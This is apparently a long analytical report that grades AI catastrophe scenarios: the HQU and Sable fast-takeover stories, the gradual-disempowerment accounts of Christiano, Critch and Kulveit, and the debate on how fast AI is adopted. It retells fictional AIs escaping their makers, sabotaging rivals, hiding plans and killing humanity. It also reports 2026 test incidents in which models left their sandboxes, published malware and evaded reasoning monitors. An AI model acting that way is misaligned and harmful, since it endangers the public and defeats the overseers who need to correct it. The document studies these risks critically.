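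OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can stop, and will do so when one of its own models gives it a specific reason. AI 2040 said in July that the winner of the race was unlikely to slow down unilaterally to reduce existential risk. An eleven-day pause does not refute this. Plan A calls for a ten-year delay, during which a company would have to watch its competitors and trust the inspectors, and OpenAI resumed before either became a problem. The pause is better evidence for Kokotajlo's newer idea of starting with domestic rules, since it shows that a halt is technically manageable within one company.

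The treaty's date now looks more doubtful than the possibility of a treaty. In July, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was already the end of 2028, before the agreement in his story. His team's November forecast puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that is right, a president who takes office in January 2029 and then opens negotiations with China would be trying to prevent something that had already begun.

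## Stories of fast takeover by a single AI system

In *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, people have months or years to notice that something is going wrong. In two other widely read stories, the decisive change happens in a single night at a single company, and nobody there sees it happen. One is *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. The other fills the middle chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. Both stories depict a sudden jump in ability and a single winner, which are among the possibilities Clarke and Martin compared.

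### The two plots

In Branwen's story, a researcher at a fictional technology company starts a routine experiment and goes out for the evening. The experiment trains a system called HQU on a huge range of tasks with numerical rewards. Overnight, HQU finds a much better design by chance and works out that it is a program in training. One of its training texts is about "Clippy", an AI that turns on its makers. HQU assigns a tiny probability to being Clippy, estimates how much reward Clippy could give itself by taking control, and begins to act as Clippy would. It copies itself out of the company. Within a week it runs on about a billion devices and has destroyed the one larger system that recognised the danger. Within a month it has apparently killed everyone with tiny machines.

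SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the book's story of an AI takeover. A company called Galvanic has trained Sable, an AI system that remembers what it learns, reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more chips it runs on. Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to solve mathematical problems. Sable concludes that it could accomplish more without Galvanic's restrictions, and it arranges for later versions of itself to share its plans. It spends months gathering money, computing power and human helpers, and sabotages rival companies. Then it sets off a pandemic that leaves people dependent on its cures and its robots. Three years after the overnight run, Sable comes to understand its own workings and improves itself into a superintelligence. It then consumes the Earth for materials and energy, killing everyone still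 alive.

### Four assumptions, tested in pairs

Both plots depend on the same four assumptions: a system suddenly becomes much more capable, no rival comes close to it, it keeps its goals as it grows, and the people who could stop it fail to. The plots differ in how much support they give for these assumptions.

| Assumption | What Branwen does | What Yudkowsky and Soares do |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden gain in ability | Defends it in part, with half a dozen possible causes and an admission that the odds were poor | Assert it in the story, and sketch alternatives on the book's website |
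| No close rival | Defends it: the largest rival is slow because people check its work | Assert it in the story, and defend it on the website as their best guess |
| Lasting goals | Explains where the goal comes from, but only asserts that it survives in a successor | Defend it: Sable puts off improving itself to protect its goals |
| Weak defenders | Asserts it, with satire: nobody is watching | Make the company fairly careful, and argue that stronger defences would fail too |

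HQU's leap is consistent with the weak defences around it. In the story, companies have to report only experiments that use more than a set amount of computing power. HQU stays below the limit, so the researcher doesn't have to give a month's notice or go through an ethics review. A regulator who looks only at size will miss a small system that gets lucky. The leap is harder to reconcile with the lack of rivals. HQU used perhaps a hundredth of the computing power of the story's largest system, so another small experiment could get just as lucky. But HQU wins so quickly that it needs only a week or two without an equal.

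Branwen's story handles the AI's goals less convincingly. Within days, the escaped system trains a far larger successor from scratch. HQU's makers failed to control its goals, and Branwen gives no reason why HQU should do any better, yet the successor carries on with the same plan. This is odd because the system is otherwise absurdly cautious. It launches the world's remaining missiles, apparently towards the stars, because it can't be completely sure that no other civilisation exists. A system that cautious should see a stronger AI on its own planet as a greater threat than distant aliens. The story therefore only partly meets the criterion of internal consistency.

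Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem. Sable doesn't make itself smarter at first, because it doesn't know how to do so without changing what it wants. It does build a specialist AI that is smarter than Sable in biomedicine and follows orders. These choices are consistent, since a narrow tool may be easier to control than a general mind. But waiting gives Sable's rivals three years to catch up, so the story needs a reason why none of them does.

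On the book's website, in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a single leader is easier to write about and also realistic. ChatGPT, they point out, was basically alone in its class when it came out, although other companies had similar systems. They compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a small difference decides everything. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, after 100 generations there would be

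at 0.98 new neutrons for each old one: 1,000 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 133

at 1.02 new neutrons for each old one: 1,000 × 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7,245

The reactor comparison shows how much a threshold can matter, but not that AI has one. It also creates a problem for the story. A reactor at 0.98 needs only a small improvement to reach 1.02, so a rival just below the threshold could soon cross it too. Crossing first gives a lasting lead only to a system that then grows quickly, and Sable has chosen not to. Sable therefore has to protect its lead through sabotage, and it cannot reach some military laboratories. The pandemic solves this problem too, since the world turns its AI chips over to Sable's search for cures. The story meets the criterion of internal consistency, but only by adding events that need to be plausible themselves.

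*Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that if the company had taken no precautions, readers might have thought the AI won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. Galvanic has tested its safety measures on earlier models, but the measures fail because Sable's way of thinking changes during the night. The assumption that the defenders are weak therefore depends on the assumption that the AI improves suddenly. If Sable had changed over two years, the engineers would have had a chance to study the versions in between.

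### Does the story need a leap?

Reviewers have mostly criticized the sudden gain. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and so had a rival story to defend, objects in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that Sable's ability to become much smarter by running on more chips is an extra, unjustified assumption. He thinks it moves the story away from what moderates expect, which is many AI systems improving over years, and towards MIRI's picture of one system that turns dangerous at a particular moment. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, they should have defended it, because it is where they and the moderates disagree, and that if they don't, including it unfairly favours their conclusion.

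Alexander also finds the twists unnecessary, because he expects companies to hand control of the economy to AI for ordinary commercial reasons. His criticism of the plot makes the ending more believable, because it implies that an AI could gain control without the theft, sabotage and disease Sable uses. In *AI 2027*, people hand over that control willingly.

Clara Collier argues more broadly in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the story and much of the book depend on AI progressing sharply from below human ability to far above it. She says this idea gets two sentences in the introduction and no defence. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose an AI that can't improve itself much until after it has defeated humanity, to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Vaniver (2025), commenting on *More Was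 Possible*, cites the page on which Sable considers improving itself and decides against it.

Collier conceded in the discussion that she had used too extreme a term, but she maintained that the story depends on a radical break between Sable and earlier systems. She argued that if Sable were only a stronger version of those systems, what engineers learned from them should help to contain it, so that knowledge could be useless only if Sable were radically new. Another participant replied that Galvanic's three technical advances are no stranger than the changes between generations of OpenAI's models, and that earlier AI systems in the book had already thought about avoiding retraining.

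The same reply fairly answers the dilemma by noting that safety measures have often failed under conditions their designers hadn't tried. That is a good reason to expect failures, but Collier is still right about the story as written. The Sable story postpones an intelligence explosion but still relies on a sudden break, which is a different thing. In a single night, Sable's thinking becomes both more powerful and unreadable to Galvanic's monitors. One commenter noted that these changes could happen separately.

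Sable can admittedly do a lot of thinking in one night. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story, quotes the book's calculation that Sable produces 100 lists of numbers a second on each of 200,000 chips for sixteen hours, or more than a trillion lists. If each list were worth one word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think as much. This makes a large overnight change easier to believe if more thinking produces better thinking, which the book simply assumes.

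The video shows that the story can work without this leap, which Alexander calls a "deus ex machina". Its Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and has no special ability to combine them, because the video's makers wanted it to resemble a scaled-up version of current language models. However, none of the changes that AI in Context lists gives Sable an equal rival.

Both stories partly meet the criterion of traceability. Branwen supplies annotated references and shows his arithmetic, so a reader can check it. In his story, the devices the AI captures give it about 1,000 times the computing power of the largest earlier experiment. He says this is 90% of all the computing power ever used on such experiments, but by the formula he gives in the same passage it would be 99.9%, an error that doesn't affect the plot. His references support the individual techniques, but not the claim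 that together they would produce a takeover within weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares explain many of their choices unusually frankly on their website but, as Collier complains, they don't defend the event that starts their plot.

### An easy call

Yudkowsky and Soares answer complaints about the story's details by arguing, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, that nobody can know which breakthroughs will come in which order, but that an endpoint is an "easy call" when almost all paths lead to it. In the book they compare this to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where anyone can predict that Stockfish will win but not which moves it will make. SuperSummary reports that they present only the story's ending as a prediction and everything before it as illustration.

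The principle is sound, and it agrees with the point that an ending can be much more likely than any one story that leads there. It excuses Yudkowsky and Soares from showing that Sable would raise money in one way and not another. But it can't excuse an assumption that every path shares. Suppose that every route to extinction requires an AI system to have goals people wouldn't endorse, to be capable of defeating humanity, and to face no effective resistance in time. If each of these is 80% likely given the ones before it, then the probability of extinction can't exceed

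0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

however many routes there are. A hundred stories with the same three premises would not raise it.

The case therefore depends on the argument around the story rather than on the story itself. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, writing that the case rests on the first part of the book, "as opposed to the story details". Jakub Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), also places the dispute in that argument.

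The comparison with Stockfish is weaker than it looks, because people's confidence in Stockfish rests on a great many games played under fixed rules from an equal starting position. If a grandmaster started with an extra queen, the prediction would change. Collier similarly thinks takeover depends on how people and other AI systems respond as well as on intelligence. She adds that the biologists she asked doubted that anyone could do the story's biological engineering without many slow experiments.

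The comparison also doesn't fit the plot, because Stockfish stands for a superintelligence and Sable defeats humanity *before* it becomes one. The easy call applies to the last part of the story, when hardly anyone is left to resist, but not to the years in which a system well short of superintelligence has to outwit governments, armies and rival companies. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion, but it means they can't rely on superintelligence to explain the takeover.

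The same difficulty affects the answer about defences. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* argues that a superintelligence with any channel for doing good also has one for doing harm, so locking down the obvious channels wouldn't save anyone. That may be true of a superintelligence, but better defences could plausibly stop Sable in its first year, and by the time they no longer could, Sable has already won.

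Yudkowsky and Soares sketch three other ways their story could start: a breakthrough in learning, a decade of stagnation followed by a breakthrough, and slow progress with no breakthrough at all. The last has no sudden gain and is close to the accounts of gradual loss of control. However, all three end the same way, and they don't say which discovery about AI would make them expect a different ending. Their story partly meets the criterion of explicit uncertainty, because it acknowledges what might vary, but none of the variations it describes changes the outcome. Branwen's story also partly meets it. He makes clear that HQU needed luck and an inattentive company, and he has HQU consider hiding for years, but he never explores what would have happened if someone had checked the logs.

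An illustration still has to be plausible, because readers will take it as an example of how a takeover could happen. Yudkowsky and Soares say they tried to make theirs plausible. They also call it "more plausible, and thus less realistic", since the real future will contain strange details that no reader would accept in fiction. They use "plausible" to mean easy to believe, whereas the plausibility criterion in foresight research concerns evidence and causes.

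Judged by what people knew at publication, both stories are partly plausible. HQU and Sable have intelligible motives, and the early events build on known research. HQU's calculation is fairly careful. If it has one chance in 100,000 of being Clippy, Clippy's reward is worth pursuing if it is more than 100,000 times the ordinary one. But Branwen's HQU story doesn't show how a system that exists only as software gets from computers to deadly machines within a month, and the Sable story doesn't give enough reason to think that one company's system could stay ahead of all others for three years.

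### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into outside systems. The scenarios are graded on what their writers knew in 2022 or 2025, so these incidents don't change the grades, but they do make some of the assumptions look more plausible. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases, nine days after OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's later and more thorough report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth case.

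In all four cases, Anthropic had set a Claude model a security exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer evidence, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic found that its models' reasoning was biased in favour of whatever let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuit of a task.

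The incidents make weak defenders much more plausible. Branwen's sleeping researcher seemed like satire in 2022, but one of the incidents happened in January and Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search had missed it. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One of Anthropic's newer types of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. On the other hand, Anthropic had deliberately switched off the safeguards that accompany its released models, and it found that its new blocking monitors catch such behaviour reliably. In the separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

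The incidents offer little support for a sudden leap. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models and doesn't consider these a new kind of misalignment. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. This looks more like a known problem that varies from model to model than a sudden change. More than one system was involved, since Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

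Both stories depend most on the assumption that the AI has lasting goals, and the evidence for this is thin. The models in the four cases broke rules to finish a task, which resembles the start of Sable's night. But Sable then makes plans that outlast the task, recruits its later versions and hides how capable it is, and nothing in the four cases resembles that. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between copies and no attempt at concealment. One model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, though in most reruns it carried on.

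The lack of concealment counts against the view that current models already behave like Sable, but it is weaker evidence about future ones. A model that believes it is in an exercise, or has convinced itself that it is, has little reason to hide its actions. Anthropic also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which it acknowledges is incomplete. It noticed that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason to welcome the independent investigation that Anthropic arranged with METR.

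### Whom the stories challenge

A sceptical general reader probably assumes that a machine without real understanding can't be dangerous, and that someone would notice and switch it off. Branwen challenges the first belief near the end of his story, where he concedes that his AI has no consciousness and only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", but adds that the deaths are real. He also avoids the mistake, which Bareis and colleagues found in academic papers, of attributing loss of control to sentience. But he wrote for people who knew machine learning, to make the methods of 2022 look strange to them, and a general reader can't tell which of his technical terms describe real methods. For that reader, the story partly meets the criterion of challenge, but it lacks an explanation of HQU's leap that an outsider could judge.

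The Sable story meets the criterion for the same reader. Galvanic does what a sensible person would expect a company to do, and the story gives a clear reason why that might not be enough. It is less certain that readers will accept the reason. Transformer's *Book Review* criticizes the story's painful prose and flourishes from fantasy novels, and Alexander notes that each new twist gives readers a chance to decide the whole thing sounds crazy.

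Readers from the AI safety community already know the argument. Collier says that its core hasn't changed since 2008, although the technology has changed completely. Many of these readers expect gradual progress and several competing systems. The Sable story contradicts that view but gives them little reason to change it, because the story assumes the sudden break from gradual progress that they doubt. Its one surprise for them is that an AI system could take over without first improving itself. *Contra Collier on IABIED* describes this as one of the most useful things its author learned from the book. The surprise in Branwen's story is that the dangerous system might be an experiment too small to fall under any rule about computing power. For this audience, both stories only partly meet the criterion, because they don't challenge the belief that a sufficiently capable AI would turn against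 people.

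## Accounts of gradual loss of human control

HQU and Sable defeat people by deceiving and attacking them. People could also lose control of the future without any attack, if companies, governments and ordinary users each hand a little more of their work and judgement to AI for sensible reasons. *What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) explains how this might happen once AI makes measurable goals much easier to pursue than other goals. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) imagines competing companies that automate until nobody controls them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to culture and the state.

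### Pursuing what people can measure

Christiano expects machine learning, a very powerful form of trial and error, to improve persuasion much more than advice. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. They can't rely on the same method to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was any good.

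People will therefore set AI systems to work on measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as profit in place of value to customers, or fewer complaints in place of public safety. At first the stand-in and the real aim improve together. Later, the easiest way to raise profit is to manipulate customers and capture regulators, and the easiest way to reduce complaints is to suppress them. People notice these problems and fix the stand-ins, until the system is too complicated to fix without AI systems that are themselves pursuing stand-ins. Human intentions then have less and less effect on where society goes, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

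He adds a more violent possibility. Training keeps the systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well, so training doesn't reliably remove it. Such systems make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many failed together. A war or a cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures. This ending is closer to the takeover stories, but it involves many systems, none of which needs a master plan.

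### Companies that nobody steers

Critch's main story, "The Production Web", begins with software that can do a manager's job. Companies that use it make decisions faster, and the others copy them or fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can show the harm to consumers that a case under competition law would require. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely placate them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' factories and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

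Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or decline. Critch compares the way the versions converge to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Anyone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

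### Institutions that no longer need people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because they need people to function. A person can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer has earned money too. Wages account for about 60% of American output, and consumer spending for about 70%. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want.

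Culture depends on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies can become. If AI systems can create, spread and act on ideas by themselves, an idea can keep spreading even as it harms people.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can take less notice of their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need public consent even less.

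Each change makes the others worse. For example, companies that gain from replacing workers use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. Remedies can also shift the problem. If a state pays everyone an income from taxes on AI, people can buy food again, but they now rely for their income on a state that doesn't need their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy.

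### A mechanism or a story?

Spaniol and Rowland's third question is whether a text is a narrative. The Production Web passes, since one event leads to another and companies, banks and governments respond. Christiano's text barely passes, because it has no named actors and most of its changes happen "eventually". *Gradual Disempowerment* is a theory with two possible end states. Clarke and Martin were more generous and included both Christiano's text and The Production Web in their comparison. It seems more accurate to call only The Production Web a scenario and to treat the other two texts as mechanisms from which somebody could write one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) attempts this with a flowchart in which people lose their jobs to AI and then can't afford to survive. The flowchart covers only the economic part of the argument.

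Critch's versions are an unusual kind of scenario set, because he changes the details to show that the structure stays the same. They do not meet the criterion of differentiation, and he didn't intend them to. (He also tells two very short stories about automated war, which do have a different structure.)

Christiano writes that "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", which is the problem with the ten-step story that has only an 11% chance of coming true. Describing a mechanism avoids this problem because the same mechanism can work through many different sequences of events. Critch doesn't have to predict whether managers or engineers will lose their jobs first, and Kulveit and colleagues don't have to predict which country will lead.

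The disadvantage is that readers have fewer chances to catch a mistake. Critch's last version of The Production Web, which has dates, shows what they are missing. On Day 1, a company releases software for organisations that run themselves. In the second year, these organisations start to cover the Earth with factories, each of which produces five more factories a day. Even if every factory shut down after one day, a single factory would have

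5¹³ ≈ 1.2 billion

descendants in the thirteenth generation, less than two weeks later. Yet the story has the expansion take months. Critch does say that each factory shuts down once its resources run out, but not how this would stretch two weeks into months. The undated versions avoid this problem only because they contain no numbers.

Good news also can't count as evidence against these accounts, because they predict it. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while, and thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic growth and perhaps less crime. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation. All of this could be true, but the authors then need to say what observation would show that they are mistaken.

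Kulveit and colleagues come closest to doing so. They propose tracking labour's share of output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and how complicated laws become. But they set no thresholds or dates, and they leave the location of any tipping points to future research. They also quote a bolder statement from 2024 by Critch, who saw an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, most likely between 2030 and 2040. His number may be badly wrong, but he shows that an author can give dates and probabilities without inventing a plot.

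The mechanism is easy to follow in all three texts. Kulveit and colleagues meet the traceability criterion because they state six claims in order and support them with research on taxation, cultural evolution and automation. Christiano and Critch only partly meet it, because Christiano gives reasons but almost no evidence, and Critch never shows why competition would be strong enough to drive his companies to the outcome he describes.

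### What would stop the process

The authors all name things that could interrupt the process, and explain why these might fail.

| Account | What could stop it | Why that might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, measurable goals | Better measures, restrictions on manipulation, popular reform movements | The system outgrows human understanding; states that slow down fall behind |
| Christiano, systems that seek influence | Testing, a clear warning, less reliance on automation | The systems learn to pass the tests; reducing reliance is expensive |
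| Critch | Less competitive pressure, better ways for companies and states to cooperate | Strict countries lose business to lax ones |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Human oversight, taxes on AI, limits on what AI may own, stronger democratic institutions | The more a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it; countries that adopt it alone fall behind |

Christiano adds that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into doing more.

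In every account, those who slow down alone fall behind. The critical uncertainty is therefore how quickly they fall behind, and nobody estimates this. Suppose that half the world's capital belongs to owners who insist that people approve all important decisions, and that this lowers their return from 10% a year to 5%. If everyone reinvests everything, the cautious owners' share after 30 years is

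1.05³⁰ / (1.05³⁰ + 1.10³⁰) ≈ 20%

If the loss from human approval is only half a percentage point, cautious owners still have 47%. People would then have decades to negotiate common rules, and these owners would still be powerful enough to demand them. A large loss would make the paper's pessimistic conclusion much easier to accept.

All three accounts partly meet the criterion of explicit uncertainty. They identify cooperation as the most important factor, but none even briefly describes a future in which it succeeds. Christiano went further in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he posted in April 2021 after reading Critch's story. He placed his own story at roughly the tenth to twentieth percentile on each of several scales and listed ways it could go differently.

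### Why would anyone let go?

The main objection to these accounts is that AI systems have owners. If the systems do what their owners want, it is hard to see why owners, voters or states would let themselves lose control.

Christiano avoids the objection by describing what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment", that is, if nobody has learned to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. His account therefore meets the criterion of internal consistency, but readers can learn little from it about a world in which alignment works.

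Critch claims that aligning particular systems or companies would not be enough, but The Production Web doesn't support this claim very well. The companies in the story pursue opaque goals left over from training that rewarded productive business practices. Software that did what shareholders wanted would presumably not use up the oxygen they need to live, so the disaster seems to depend on misaligned software. Critch has since explained that boards would find regular check-ins with their software too slow and would tell it to act without them, so even fairly obedient software would end up doing things the board would not have chosen. This explanation is believable, but the story leaves it out and so only partly meets the criterion.

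Kulveit and colleagues answer that society as a whole can move away from what people want even if every AI system carries out its own task faithfully and no individual wants the result. Tom Davidson, who also criticised Plan A, found this unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he calls very rough, he accepts that people would lose their wages but argues that some would still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems do earn wages, copying them is so cheap that competition could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. On his account, power would become extremely concentrated, but some people would still hold it.

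Davidson applies the same reasoning to culture and the state. AI may produce most films and arguments, but people with money decide which ones succeed. The United States, China and the leading AI companies answer to perhaps a few dozen people, who would have truthful, superhuman advisers to warn them that they were about to lose everything. He sees no reason why so few people couldn't agree. If alignment is solved, he guesses that the disempowerment of *everyone* is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

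In a reply under Davidson's post, Kulveit questions whether formal power remains real power. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, though the King no longer decides what happens to it. Ownership and taxation both rely on the state to enforce them, so they can't protect people if the state stops responding to them. On culture, he notes that anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money can influence what Elon Musk thinks. He also expects a government's AI to be loyal to the government as an institution rather than to its leader. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist.

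Davidson asks in turn why leaders wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's instructions. Kulveit's point about institutions is good, since presidents and chief executives already struggle to make large organisations obey them. But those leaders have never had advisers that could read every file and explain exactly where their orders weren't being carried out. *Gradual Disempowerment* only partly meets the criterion of internal consistency, because it doesn't explain why the last powerful people would give up their power. This objection offers most readers little reassurance, since Davidson and Kulveit largely agree about what would happen to people who own no capital.

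In a LessWrong discussion, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an alignment researcher also objected that corrigible AI, which helps people correct it, would solve this sort of problem. But such AI would help whoever is entitled to correct it. If that is a company, its customers and former employees may be no better off.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the theory he was criticising, and so supplied much of the story it lacks. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, spread over several rival blocs. Their customers prefer systems that flatter them, and come to believe that there is nothing wrong with AI pursuing its own projects. Warnings sound like personal attacks. Countries can't make binding agreements, because checking a rival's AI would mean inspecting its code and training data, and the rival fears that the inspector would leak them. In the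 end, more than 99% of what AI systems produce serves goals of no value to people. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. He notes that cultures often change radically because older generations die, and that in this future they might not die.

### Resistance

Another commenter under Davidson's post noticed that British monarchs didn't lose their power quietly, which weakens the example of the King. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings had the execution of Louis XVI as a warning.

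*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, almost every reaction to AI speeds up the loss of control. Jedlička thinks this is unrealistic, because people interpret what is happening to them and organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between people whose living depends on AI companies and people whom AI has pushed aside.

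Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution, and argue that governments with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it. But they say little about the period before governments have such systems, when people could organise while the state still needs human police officers who might refuse an order. Jedlička concedes, though, that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect. History gives good reason to expect conflict over automation, but it is much weaker evidence that the people resisting would win.

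Kulveit and colleagues also say that the links between the economy, culture and the state are neutral towards human interests, so these links could protect people as well as harm them. People who still had the vote could use it to limit what companies do, and those limits could help them keep it. Kulveit and colleagues show how a harmful feedback loop would work, but not why it should be stronger than a protective one.

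Jedlička also objects to the assumption that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly, so the three largest economies may follow different paths. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the cautious eventually lose out to their competitors. Whether that takes ten years or a hundred again depends on how much of a disadvantage caution is. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore only partly meets the criterion of plausibility. Companies and states have clear motives for each step, but the people who lose from it have equally clear motives to resist, and these get much less attention. Critch's scenario, in which governments give up because a shutdown would mean civil war, also only partly meets the criterion. Christiano's meets it because he assumes less. He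 expects large popular movements for reform and explains that they would be badly aimed because people could by then no longer understand the system they wanted to change.

### Whom the accounts challenge

*Gradual Disempowerment* meets the criterion of challenge for both AI optimists and safety researchers. Many in both groups have believed that everything will be fine if AI systems do what people ask, though optimists expect this to happen anyway and safety researchers think it will take hard work. Kulveit and colleagues give them a reason to doubt that it is enough. Optimists' favourite argument is that earlier technology made most people better off, and the paper's reply is that companies and governments still needed workers after adopting that technology.

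Davidson's reaction is useful evidence that the text can challenge readers without persuading them, though he is only one reader. He didn't accept the conclusion, but he agreed that culture becomes more dangerous when it no longer depends on productive people, and that people could lose power without any AI trying to seize it.

Critch wrote for people already worried about extinction, especially AI researchers, and wanted them to pay attention to competition between companies as well as to individual systems. His scenario only partly meets the criterion, because an alignment researcher can carry on as before by replying that the companies in it are misaligned.

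Christiano challenges a different belief, that an AI catastrophe would begin with one powerful system surprising its makers. His account meets the criterion for readers who held that view in 2019, but it does not challenge the belief that alignment is enough.

None of the three accounts would surprise a reader who already thinks that people lost control of markets and bureaucracies long ago. Kulveit and colleagues cite Leggett's comparison of runaway AI to capitalism. Such a reader might need more persuading that anything about AI is new.

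## Two accounts of AI's effect on the economy

How quickly a cautious company falls behind depends partly on how fast its competitors can put AI to use. Two widely read essays reach opposite conclusions about that speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy. Ten months later, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known by its headline, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over so much office work within two years that the American economy goes into crisis. In both essays, AI itself keeps improving, so the main critical uncertainty between them is the speed of adoption.

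### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They expect its effects to be profound but slow, because a better AI method changes nothing in the economy until somebody turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations rearrange their work around it. *AI as Normal Technology* explains what slows each stage, and Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example of each.

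| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Hardware, cost, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation, or building products | An AI code editor | AI is less reliable than it is capable, and organisations leave much of what they know unwritten |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to change their habits and learn the risks |
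| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Companies, laws and social norms have to change |

Electricity is their main precedent. Its benefits hardly showed in the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training people differently.

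Some AI products are slow to build because they have to learn in the real world. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Even easily available AI is used sparingly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

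This account meets the criterion of plausibility, since each delay has a known cause and a historical precedent. Precedents can mislead, though, because AI might help to design the next factory, which electricity never did. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but says it does not follow that AI is normal.

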